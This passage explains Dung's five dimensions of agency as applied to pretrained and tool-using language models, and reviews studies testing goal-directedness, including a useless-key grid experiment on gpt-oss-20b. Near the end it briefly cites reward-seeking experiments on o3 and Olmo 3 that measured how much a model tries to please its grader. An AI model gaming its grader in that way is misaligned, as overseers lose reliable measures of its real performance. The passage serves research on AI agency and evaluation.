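Whether a predictor can do what agents do is a separate question from whether it has a standing goal, one that persists across prompts. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung divides agency into five dimensions, so a system can score high on some and low on others. The table applies these dimensions to a pretrained model by itself and to the same model inside a program that gives it a goal and lets it use tools. Dung himself judges the autonomy and efficacy of language models on their own, and the other judgements in the table are applications of his account.

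| Dimension | What it requires | Model by itself | Model in an agent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Disputed | Yes, if it reliably pursues the goal in its prompt |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; at higher levels, learning and forming new goals | No, it waits for a prompt | Some, because the program keeps it running |
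| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | No, it only produces text | Yes, through its tools |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Not from pretraining | It can imitate planners |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on its reasons | Unclear | Unclear |

The program that runs the model supplies most of the system's autonomy and efficacy, so it can make the system much more of an agent without changing the model's weights. A developer who tests the model only by itself could therefore underestimate what it will do with tools.

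Dung considers goal-directedness the most basic dimension of agency, without which a system isn't an agent at all. Dung thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. By that standard, even a pretrained model is minimally goal-directed, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it is not.

Dung's own example of a pocket calculator counts against this attribution. Dung writes that a calculator doesn't have the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. Similarly, a pretrained model in use returns probabilities when prompted and does nothing to improve its predictions if they are poor. In any case, a goal of accurate prediction would be dangerous only if it led the model to try to make events in the world more predictable, and pretraining doesn't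 reward that.

### Testing for goals

To find out where goal-directed behaviour comes from, researchers need to test a model before and after its later training. They also need to separate having a goal from being able to achieve it, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. A 2025 study by Tom Everitt and colleagues separated the two by accounting for a model's abilities, and found that goal-directedness was measurably different from performance.

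*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on grids like those in Okcu and colleagues' study of beliefs and actions. The model had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and grids with more walls, but did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal. This is some evidence that it was pursuing the goal rather than following a habit tied to a particular layout.

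The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up 17 percent of the time. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On other grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 percent of attempts. It reached the goal 71 percent of the time on those grids, compared with 76 percent on identical grids without a key.

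A system that valued the key only as a means to the goal would have ignored it once the door was gone. Picking it up anyway looks more like a habit, perhaps learned from stories and games in which keys usually matter. But Arghal and colleagues tested only the finished model, after reinforcement learning, so the habit could have come from that stage or from the earlier training on prediction.

The reward-seeking experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 come closer to the comparison needed, but they measured how much a model tries to please its grader, which is only one possible goal. Running the useless-key test on an open model after each stage of training would show whether the habit was present after pretraining and whether reinforcement learning weakened it.
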